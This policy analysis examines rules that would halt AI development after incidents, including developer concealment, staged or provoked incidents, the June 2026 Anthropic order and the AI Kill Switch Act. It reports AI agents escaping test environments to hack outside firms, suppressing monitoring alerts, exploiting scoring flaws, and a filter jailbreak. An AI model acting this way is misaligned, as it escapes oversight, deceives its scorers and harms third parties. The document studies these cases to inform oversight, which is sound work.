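A developer can avoid looking for incidents. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company can keep it from starting by not searching its logs. New York's wording is better because a company that has the facts cannot delay the deadline by declining to conclude that an incident occurred, but it does not require companies to collect those facts. In one documented case, OpenAI failed to run its monitors on its hacking tests in May 2026, though nobody has shown that the company was trying to stay ignorant.

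A developer can also relabel an incident as a test. The exception for tests in California's and New York's laws depends on what the developer designed a test to elicit, which the developer knows better than anyone. There is no documented case of an AI company misusing this exception. The clearest example of relabeling comes from Uber, where hackers stole data on 57 million people in 2016. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had the company pay the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely saying they had taken no data. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction in 2022. Regulators could make relabeling much harder by having developers register the purpose and limits of each risky test before it begins.

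Understating the harm is an effective way to avoid any rule triggered by a numerical threshold. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP told Congress that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking from its well and withheld higher internal estimates. Government scientists later put the flow above 50,000 barrels a day, and in 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress. If $1 billion in damage triggered a halt, a developer would have a strong incentive to report $900 million instead.

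But a first estimate can also be too low because of an honest mistake. Perez points out that OpenAI's initial account of the Hugging Face attack described a single system straying in pursuit of its goal. Two later reports described about 1,200 agents. OpenAI published one of those reports and invited the investigators who wrote the other, so it was more likely unaware of the attack's scale at first than hiding it.

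Finally, a developer can admit the harm but dispute the cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that Meta and Anthropic traced their models' break-ins at outside companies to the same mistake by a contractor, Irregular, which had allowed the models onto the internet. This is a fairly good defense in Meta's case, because the testers had told the model to hack a fictitious company and it attacked a real one whose website used the same name. New York's act expressly lets a large developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. A halt rule should allow that argument too, since the developer will sometimes be right, but the dispute could go on for months while training continues.

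### Cruise, October 2023

The best-documented case of a company withholding an AI incident from regulators involves Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

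Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the company had tried to play all of it but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The law firm blamed bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found no plan to deceive them.

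That conclusion came from a firm Cruise was paying. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging, which a bad connection can't explain. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The DMV received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. It gave two main reasons: the cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The fines came later:

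- $112,500 to California's utilities commission
- $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator
- $500,000 to settle the criminal case

These add up to about $2.1 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of the suspension. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

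By withholding the dragging, Cruise gave the DMV a second reason to suspend its permits and probably made the suspension harder to lift. The formula omits this effect because it assumes that a halt does a company the same harm whether the company confesses or gets caught. Nobody knows whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been candid. It was also very likely to get caught, since the crash happened on a city street, the victim survived, and another agency knew what had happened. By contrast, when an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's own computers, there may be no outside witnesses.

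### The OpenAI dismissals and California's lawsuit

Two disputes at OpenAI in autumn 2026 are relevant to whether outsiders can learn of such incidents. Neither has established that the company concealed a qualifying incident.

On October 9, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no further detail.

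Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

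Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, especially of exploitable security flaws. But the three also wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement over safety. That could be true even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, because colleagues who don't know what is allowed may avoid saying things that are permitted.

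The second dispute is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

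According to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He described "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

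The gap between 80 and 27, the most striking allegation, does not prove concealment. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor or confined to OpenAI's own systems, and the company gave investigators the higher figure. The allegation that it refused to describe them all is more serious, because without descriptions nobody can judge how many mattered. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

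The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation per incident, the penalty would be about $400,000. The court could count many more violations, such as one for each misled customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The lawsuit may discourage disclosure as well as punish the lack of it. Boone notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's own early October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research paper, which found more capable models harder to supervise. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed that some of the evidence came from OpenAI's own disclosures.

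### Why companies disclosed anyway

Developers nevertheless disclosed a great deal in 2026 that made them look bad, which suggests that they don't simply hide whatever they can. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted in its August report on the attack that agents had read 956 stored secrets on its own systems and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Anthropic found its own break-ins by searching old transcripts and published them, although it could probably have kept quiet for some time.

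Several motives could explain why the companies disclosed their incidents. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI was unlikely to stay hidden. By August, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told the company to keep its records. Once OpenAI had confessed, its rivals could do so with less embarrassment, and a later leak would have looked worse. The companies also employ many people who care about safety and might have quit or talked if the incidents had been kept secret. Some executives may have thought that other developers needed the warning.

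The law also attached fairly light consequences to disclosure. OpenAI did pause training, at real expense, but it chose the length and the terms. No developer had to decide whether to disclose an incident when doing so could bring an order stopping its frontier training for months, so the record of 2026 is only weak evidence of what developers would do under a halt rule. That record also includes less voluntary admissions, such as OpenAI's about the German wiki.

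### Raising the chance of discovery

Employees are the most obvious source of information. Suppose that 100 people at a company know about an incident, as at Cruise, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a halt would cost the company $500 million, the fine needed to make reporting the incident worthwhile then falls to about $290 million. If fear cuts each person's chance of telling the authorities to 0.3%, the chance of discovery drops to 26% and the necessary fine rises to $1.4 billion. In practice, employees' decisions are not independent because whatever frightens one usually frightens the rest, so a chilling effect is more damaging than the formula implies.

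California's Senate Bill 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), though the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

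The California protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found the hospital logs by chance might have to rely on older, more general laws. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and superiors or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. Even if Korbak's account is entirely accurate, this section might not have protected those conversations. Lawmakers could extend it to reports made to approved evaluators, while still letting companies punish people who publish exploitable flaws.

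Regulators could also pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same rule would give informants a strong incentive to report if a fine could reach $1 billion, but California caps fines at $1 million, so they would never qualify for a reward.

Outside investigators can raise the chance of discovery without requiring an employee to risk their career. They would need the enforceable right to evidence that Perez proposes, and California's experience supports making that right enforceable. Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30, and 47 days later it was complaining to a court about missing details. An evaluator already working inside the company could have read the logs in July and reported a qualifying incident, provided its contract allowed it to do so without the company's permission.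 An evaluator that depends on the company to invite it back the next year may still be tempted to soften its findings.

### Making honesty cheaper

A rule can also reward developers that come forward. If self-reporting reduces the cost of the halt by a fraction d, the fine needed falls to

F ≥ H(1 − d − q)/q

If a halt costs $500 million and a hidden incident has a 30% chance of discovery, halving the halt's cost for developers that self-report reduces the fine needed to deter hiding from $1.17 billion to about $333 million. Cutting that cost by 70% removes the need for a fine.

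A halt is supposed to keep a dangerous model from doing more harm, and a model does not become safer because its developer was honest. A board could reasonably waive fines for a developer that reports its own incident, or let it resume sooner because it handed over good evidence, but the developer should still have to pass the tests that show the fault is gone. The US Environmental Protection Agency makes a similar distinction. It can waive the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through systematic checks and promptly report it, and it reduces that part by 75% if they find the violation some other way, which sensibly rewards companies for checking. But the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, so an equivalent for AI would not cover most qualifying incidents.

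Developers would have even less reason to hide incidents if reports were kept separate from decisions to halt development. As in aviation, they could report confidentially to an office with no power to stop anyone. California and New York already exempt incident reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) adds that even the versions California's lawmakers receive may omit what companies call trade secrets. Confidentiality makes reporting easier for developers, but an office that could never share what it learned might find out that a model was about to hurt people and be unable to warn anyone. It would need an exception for imminent danger, like the 24-hour rules in both states.

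This arrangement suits near misses and precursors, which outsiders may never hear about unless the developer volunteers them. It suits deaths less well. The hospital's records already show the twelve deaths, but the developer can still hide the agent's part in them, so the board needs the agent's logs more than an admission from the developer. Courts sometimes let a jury assume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed was unfavorable to that party. A halt rule could go further and presume that the model caused the harm whenever its developer cannot produce the logs.

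## Staged, provoked and fabricated incidents

A rule that attributes an incident to the model whenever its developer cannot produce the logs would give the developer's enemies a reason to destroy those logs. Every halt rule creates some incentive for sabotage, because stopping a company's training for months could be very valuable to someone else.

A false trigger can be fabricated, staged or provoked. A fabricated incident did not happen. A staged incident happened because someone secretly arranged it. In a provoked incident, someone deliberately induced a real model to misbehave.

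| Kind | In the invented hospital case | What investigators would find |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The nurses made an ordinary mistake, and someone forged logs of a drug switch that the agent never made | The hospital's purchase records contradict the logs |
| Staging | An employee ordered the switch, then hid the instruction so that the agent seemed to have acted unprompted | In reruns without the instruction, the agent leaves the drug alone |
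| Provocation | Someone who wanted a halt put the agent in a situation where it was likely to make the switch on its own | In the same situation, the agent makes the switch again |

### Why a provoked incident is hard to dismiss

If the board finds that an incident was fabricated, it has learned nothing about the model and can end the halt. A staged incident shows at most that the model obeys a harmful order, which is a matter for the rules on misuse. A provoked incident shows that the agent chose the dangerous action itself. That weakness is real whatever the saboteur's motive, and the same situation could arise by accident.

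A provoked incident matters more if the same conditions often arise by chance. Suppose hospitals' agents place 10 million orders a year, one order in 100,000 involves those conditions, and the agent makes the fatal switch in 40% of reruns. There would then be 100 risky orders and about 40 dangerous switches a year without any saboteur. If the conditions never arise by chance, the only danger is from people willing to create them, and restricting access to the model may be a better response than stopping training.

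Investigators should also test other developers' models in the same situation. If they all make the switch, there is little reason to stop only the company whose model the saboteur happened to pick.

### Who could gain

A rival developer could gain customers and time if an incident halted a competitor's work. In 1888 the engineer Harold Brown publicly electrocuted dogs with alternating current to win support for a legal limit on its voltage. Thomas Edison, who sold the competing direct current, had let Brown use his laboratory. The demonstrations were self-serving, but high-voltage alternating current really could kill.

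A foreign state could use a halt to catch up. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a seven-month halt in the United States would erase that lead, while a two-week halt would shrink it by about a fifteenth. States have fabricated scientific scandals before. In the 1980s, Soviet intelligence spread the story that American military scientists had created HIV.

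An investor could bet on a fall in a developer's share price and then stage an incident to cause it. In 2017 a man bombed the bus of the football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would pay out if the club's shares fell. He left letters at the scene blaming Islamists. A German court convicted him of attempted murder.

Prediction markets offer another way to profit. During the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Kalshi traders gave Fable 5 a 57% chance of returning before July 1. Bettors can sometimes influence the events they bet on. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* describes an American soldier who helped plan the operation to capture Venezuela's president and, prosecutors say, made more than $400,000 by betting on it.

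Finally, a campaigner might fake an incident to bring about a halt. In 1984 Britain's Animal Liberation Front claimed to have poisoned Mars bars in protest at experiments on monkeys. Shops removed the bars from sale before the group admitted it had made the story up. Most campaigners would never do this, and exposure would badly damage their cause, but one person willing to do it would be enough.

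False triggers could also prolong a halt. Finke warns that if countries agreed to relax limits on AI only after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could try to extend them by "purposefully instigating AI-related incidents". He gives no example of anyone doing so.

### Hoaxes so far

There is no documented case of anyone staging an AI incident to force a halt. This is only weak evidence that nobody would, because no halt rule has existed to exploit.

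Most known staged demonstrations were meant to make AI look more capable rather than more dangerous. A Tesla engineer later testified that the company's 2016 video of a car driving itself used a route that engineers had mapped in advance. False stories of dangerous AI also spread without anyone planning them. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator, then said he had misspoken and that it was only a thought experiment.

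People have also called real incidents fake. *Are You Ready for the "Rogue AI" Psy-Op?*, published on August 5, 2026 by Health Impact News, an unreliable website, treated that summer's disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as marketing and predicted a staged "rogue AI" disaster by the end of the year. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) note that many people make the milder accusation that AI companies advertise their models by warning how dangerous they are.

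That theory fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, since the victim found and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But a developer facing a halt could exploit the same suspicion by claiming that someone had staged the incident. A board therefore needs a way to test both the incidents and any claims that they were staged.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

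The closest real case is the US government's order of June 12, 2026. It began as a provoked incident would, when people deliberately got a real model to do something its developer had tried to prevent. Nobody has shown that anything was faked.

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organizations that defend against hackers. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon found a way past those filters.

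Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) helped review the bypass and concluded that Fable 5's safeguards could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

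At 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. The formal order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, arrived shortly after 5 p.m. By about 10 p.m. the company had withdrawn both models from everyone.

Officials gave several reasons:

- They feared that the models' hacking abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them", as Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* puts it.
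- They thought Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the bypass. A source close to the company denied any refusal.
- They suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to an unnamed source cited by Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the order.

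These reasons call for different remedies, since blocking one bypass would not stop a Chinese group that already had access. The order is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell from it which reason mattered most. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The bypass may therefore have given officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

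Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass had revealed only minor software flaws and that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

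The company ran these tests itself, but about 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, according to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026). The NSA found that the safeguards could fail, while Anthropic argued that this failure gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Both can be true, so a halt rule would have to specify whether a safeguard failure is enough to trigger it or whether the failure must also give attackers significant help they could not get elsewhere.

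Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had held two government advisory roles, and she thought the government's response was out of proportion. Kahn relays an unnamed source's claim that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that choosing her may have made matters worse. Her politics don't affect whether her analysis was right, but a reviewer chosen by one side is unlikely to settle a dispute.

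In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said other departments had not formally reviewed it and did not need to.

The government imposed the restrictions a day after Jassy's call and later lifted them in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It removed the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.

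Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and is one of its largest investors. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter, so Amazon stood to lose from the order. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to controls. No source establishes a hostile motive, and the simplest explanation is that Amazon found a weakness and reported it. A good halt rule should encourage such reports, even though a saboteur's report might look similar.

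### A precedent from finance

There are already cases in financial markets of people arranging a trigger to collect a payout. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a company fails to pay its debts. In 2018 the homebuilder Hovnanian agreed to miss a payment it could afford, as part of a deal for a loan from GSO, an arm of the investment firm Blackstone. GSO had bought more than $300 million of these swaps on Hovnanian and stood to receive a large payout, according to the financial news service IFR. A hedge fund on the other side of the trade sued.

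The American derivatives regulator warned that "manufactured credit events may constitute market manipulation" (CFTC, 2018). In the end, no payout was triggered (Clifford Chance, *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Briefing*, 2020). The industry then offered a new definition, under which a missed payment counts as a credit event only if it results from, or leads to, a real decline in the company's finances. ISDA (2019), the trade body that wrote the change, reasoned that people have less incentive to arrange a default if they cannot be sure it will count.

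A halt rule could similarly require that the incident come from a real fault in the model. This would exclude fabricated and staged incidents but could still allow provoked ones. It would also make the definition harder to apply. A legal commentary on Mondaq warned that the financial version might bring "subjectivity and uncertainty" into decisions that had been fairly mechanical. An AI developer could use that uncertainty to delay a justified halt.

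### Defenses, and what they cost in speed

Making a false trigger less likely to work also reduces the penalty needed to deter it. Let G be what the manipulator gains if the trigger works, p the chance that it works, q the chance of getting caught, and F the fine. Manipulation does not pay on average if

F ≥ pG/q

Suppose an investor would gain $20 million if a staged incident triggered a halt, and has a 20% chance of getting caught. If the incident has a 50% chance of triggering the halt, the fine must be at least $50 million to cancel the expected gain. If careful review cuts the chance of a halt to 10%, a $10 million fine is enough. Prison would deter many people more than either fine, though neither prison nor fines would do much to deter a foreign intelligence service.

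| Defense | Where it helps most | Where it fails | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent forensic review | Fabrication and staging | Provocation, where the weakness is real | Days to rerun the model; weeks to find out who arranged the event |
| Short provisional halt | Rivals and states that need a long halt | Investors, who need only a brief fall in price | None at the start |
| Penalties for deception | Companies and individuals within reach of the law | Foreign states | Little, unless honest witnesses hesitate |
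| Halt covering all developers | Domestic rivals | Foreign states and campaigners, who gain more | Probably weeks, because a broader halt needs stronger evidence |

Forensic review is the most useful of these defenses, but it is slow. The detailed reports appeared five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Appointing reviewers before any incident would save some time and avoid a quarrel like the one over Moussouris.

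A provisional halt lets the board act while the review continues, and it limits what a rival can gain from a hoax. But someone could try again, and 26 successive two-week halts would stop a developer for a year. After a false alarm, the board could demand stronger evidence before acting on another report from the same source. An investor might profit from a single halt, because share prices can fall within minutes of an announcement. Financial regulators could examine who had bet on the fall, as they do when suspicious trades precede a merger.

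Penalties should apply only to people who forge evidence or knowingly hide how an incident came about. Penalizing anyone who induced a model to misbehave would punish safety testers for doing their job. Under the narrower rule, Amazon's researchers should not face penalties. Testers who disclose the conditions also give investigators what they need to judge how serious the weakness is.

Halting every developer would remove a domestic rival's main reason to stage, provoke or fabricate an incident. The June order covered only Anthropic, and an official told The Information that the government was unlikely to extend it to other companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 therefore stayed on the market while Anthropic's best models were unavailable. Anthropic has since asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. But a domestic halt would help foreign competitors, and a company that was behind,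 or had just finished training a model, might lose less than the leader.

These defenses work best in sequence. In June the NSA could confirm within about a day that the bypass worked, but evidence of how much it added to the danger took far longer to assemble. A board could require a quick rerun before stopping one developer for two weeks, then wait for the full review before extending the halt to others. Somebody who provoked a real fault might still get the short halt they wanted, but the developer would also learn of a fault it needed to fix.

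## Who orders the halt, what stops and when work resumes

Aviation regulators already impose something close to a halt that begins on quickly gathered evidence and continues only if a fuller review supports it. Authorities have also halted drilling and laboratory research after accidents.

| Halt | Trigger | Who ordered it | What stopped | Length | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
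| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes that killed 346 people | Aviation regulators, including the FAA | Flights of one aircraft type | 20 months in the US | New software, pilot training and required work on every aircraft |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Two battery failures, no deaths | FAA and others | Flights of one aircraft type | About three months | An approved change to the battery system |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | An explosion that killed 11 people | US Department of the Interior | New deepwater wells at every company | About four and a half months, with a break | An end date, then compliance with new safety rules |
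| Risky virus research, 2014 | Safety lapses at federal laboratories, no deaths | White House | New federal funding for certain experiments | About three years | A new process for reviewing proposals |

### Where the precedents fit AI, and where they fail

China grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, the day after the second crash. Europe's regulator followed a day later, and the FAA acted on March 13, last of the main regulators by Perez's account. Before anyone had established the cause, the FAA stopped all 737 MAX flights except those already in the air. Airlines could fly the aircraft again once they had made the changes the FAA required. The FAA set no date for its return and did not make it wait for the crash investigations.

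The FAA could move this fast because nobody may fly an airliner without its approval, whereas no American agency licenses frontier models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei models Anthropic's proposed testing law on the FAA. The law would let the government stop only releases, just as the 737 MAX order stopped only flights and left Boeing free to keep designing aircraft. Boeing's engineers also had a specific fault to fix, in software that could push the nose down because of one bad sensor. A developer whose agents misbehave may have no such specific fault to fix.

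The grounding of the Boeing 787 is a better precedent for a halt after a near miss. In January 2013 one battery caught fire on a parked aircraft in Boston, and another failed in flight over Japan and forced an emergency landing. The FAA let the aircraft return to service before investigators had explained why the batteries failed, because Boeing had added insulation and a steel enclosure that would contain a fire and vent the smoke outside. Relying on containment without knowing the cause would be riskier with AI, because an agent, unlike a fire, might search for a way out.

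After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Department ordered a six-month stop to deepwater drilling, the closest precedent for stopping a whole industry after one company's accident. Hornbeck, a company that served the rigs, sued, and a federal judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". He objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

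The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his ruling had covered only the first order. The moratorium therefore stayed largely in effect even though the judge had ruled against it. Its economic costs continued after it ended, as rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

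An AI developer whose own models had hurt nobody would probably make Hornbeck's argument. A board could answer it by showing that the developer's models repeat the dangerous behavior under the same conditions. The analogy to oil drilling fails on competition, because the oil can still be extracted after a moratorium, while a developer that stops training may lose its lead for good.

Of the four cases, only the virus case stopped research rather than industrial work or the use of a finished technology. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

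None of the lapses had involved that kind of experiment, but they prompted officials to act on an older concern. The pause worked by withholding government funding, which would do little to stop AI companies that are funded by investors and customers. It was also incomplete, since officials later let 10 of the 21 affected projects continue.

### What AI law already allows

Seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have binding stopping requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Most are of little use for halting frontier development. In California, for example, a company must revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. Chinese regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses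 to correct violations.

Vietnam's law comes closest to an incident trigger. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension, recall or reassessment. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that a power held by so many agencies would work in an emergency.

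Only one of the binding provisions covers the general-purpose models that other products are built on, and it lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. None of the seven instruments provides for stopping training, and none fully specifies who may authorize a return to service or what evidence is required.

The count understates what governments can do, because Perez left out laws that were not written for AI. California suspended Cruise's robotaxis under its vehicle rules, and the US government used export controls against Anthropic's models. Governments can act quickly under such laws, but the laws' conditions were designed for other problems.

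### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would cover an AI system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

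The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
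- loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend

The bill defines which incidents count, although press coverage suggested that officials would decide this later. Only one of the kinds it defines requires any harm. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower than that description because an incident must already have happened, but it also covers less serious cases, and an agent that hid a trivial action might qualify.

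The Secretary could order anything "proportionate", from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. A federal appeals court could then review the order.

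The bill sets no conditions for resuming, and it does not mention training. An order to stop a model from producing output would presumably also stop reinforcement learning on that model, since the model has to attempt tasks to learn from them.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and systems not offered to outsiders. Lawyers could argue that the test exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left the test environment, but the second exclusion could still apply because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

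At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, someone would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### What companies have promised

None of the company frameworks that Perez describes names an incident as a trigger for halting development. OpenAI's framework is based on a capability level. Google DeepMind's provides for withholding a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but not for stopping one already in use. Anthropic commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two of three scenarios about what its competitors are doing. Microsoft's general standard comes a little closer. If evidence at any point shows that a system is unfit for its purpose, Microsoft must stop marketing it for that use, fix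 the problem or discontinue it. An incident could supply that evidence, but Microsoft would choose the remedy.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published them by then. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as a pause, and it was unclear who would make the final decision.

Companies have nonetheless stopped work after something went wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic undid part of a model's training after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring. In April it froze some of its reinforcement learning environments. It disclosed neither step until August 31. Two days later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported another partial pause. These decisions are encouraging, but outsiders can't rely on a company to stop work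 when it hasn't promised to.

### One model, one developer, one country or all

Halting one model is the least disruptive option, because the developer loses only a single product or project and its rivals gain little. But the order should also cover successors trained by the same method, since they may share the fault.

Stopping all of one developer's frontier training removes that risk but lets rivals get ahead. If METR's recent doubling time holds, rivals' best models would improve by a factor of about 1.6 on METR's measure during a three-month halt. Customers would leave, and researchers might too. Rivals with the same weakness would have less reason to look for it, because their training could continue.

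A national halt treats domestic rivals equally but helps foreign ones. Finke puts the American lead at seven months, so a three-month halt would use up more than 40% of it if Chinese developers kept up their pace. The AI Futures Project thinks they could not, because they learn from American models and algorithms. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. A three-month halt would then use up about a quarter of that time. Both estimates are rough, but under either one the United States could probably halt briefly without losing its lead, and would struggle to justify an open-ended halt.

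Companies could also move their training abroad, just as the drilling rigs left the Gulf, so an order should apply to a company wherever it trains. A single American state would have more trouble enforcing such an order. It might also be barred from trying, because the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would as introduced stop states from imposing some new duties on AI developers. But a sponsor's later outline would keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

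A worldwide halt would remove the advantage that foreign developers gain when only one country stops, but governments would have to agree beforehand that an incident in one country stops work in the others. China and the United States would each have to accept evidence about the other's models. A government that wanted to keep training models would have the same reason as a company to hide incidents.

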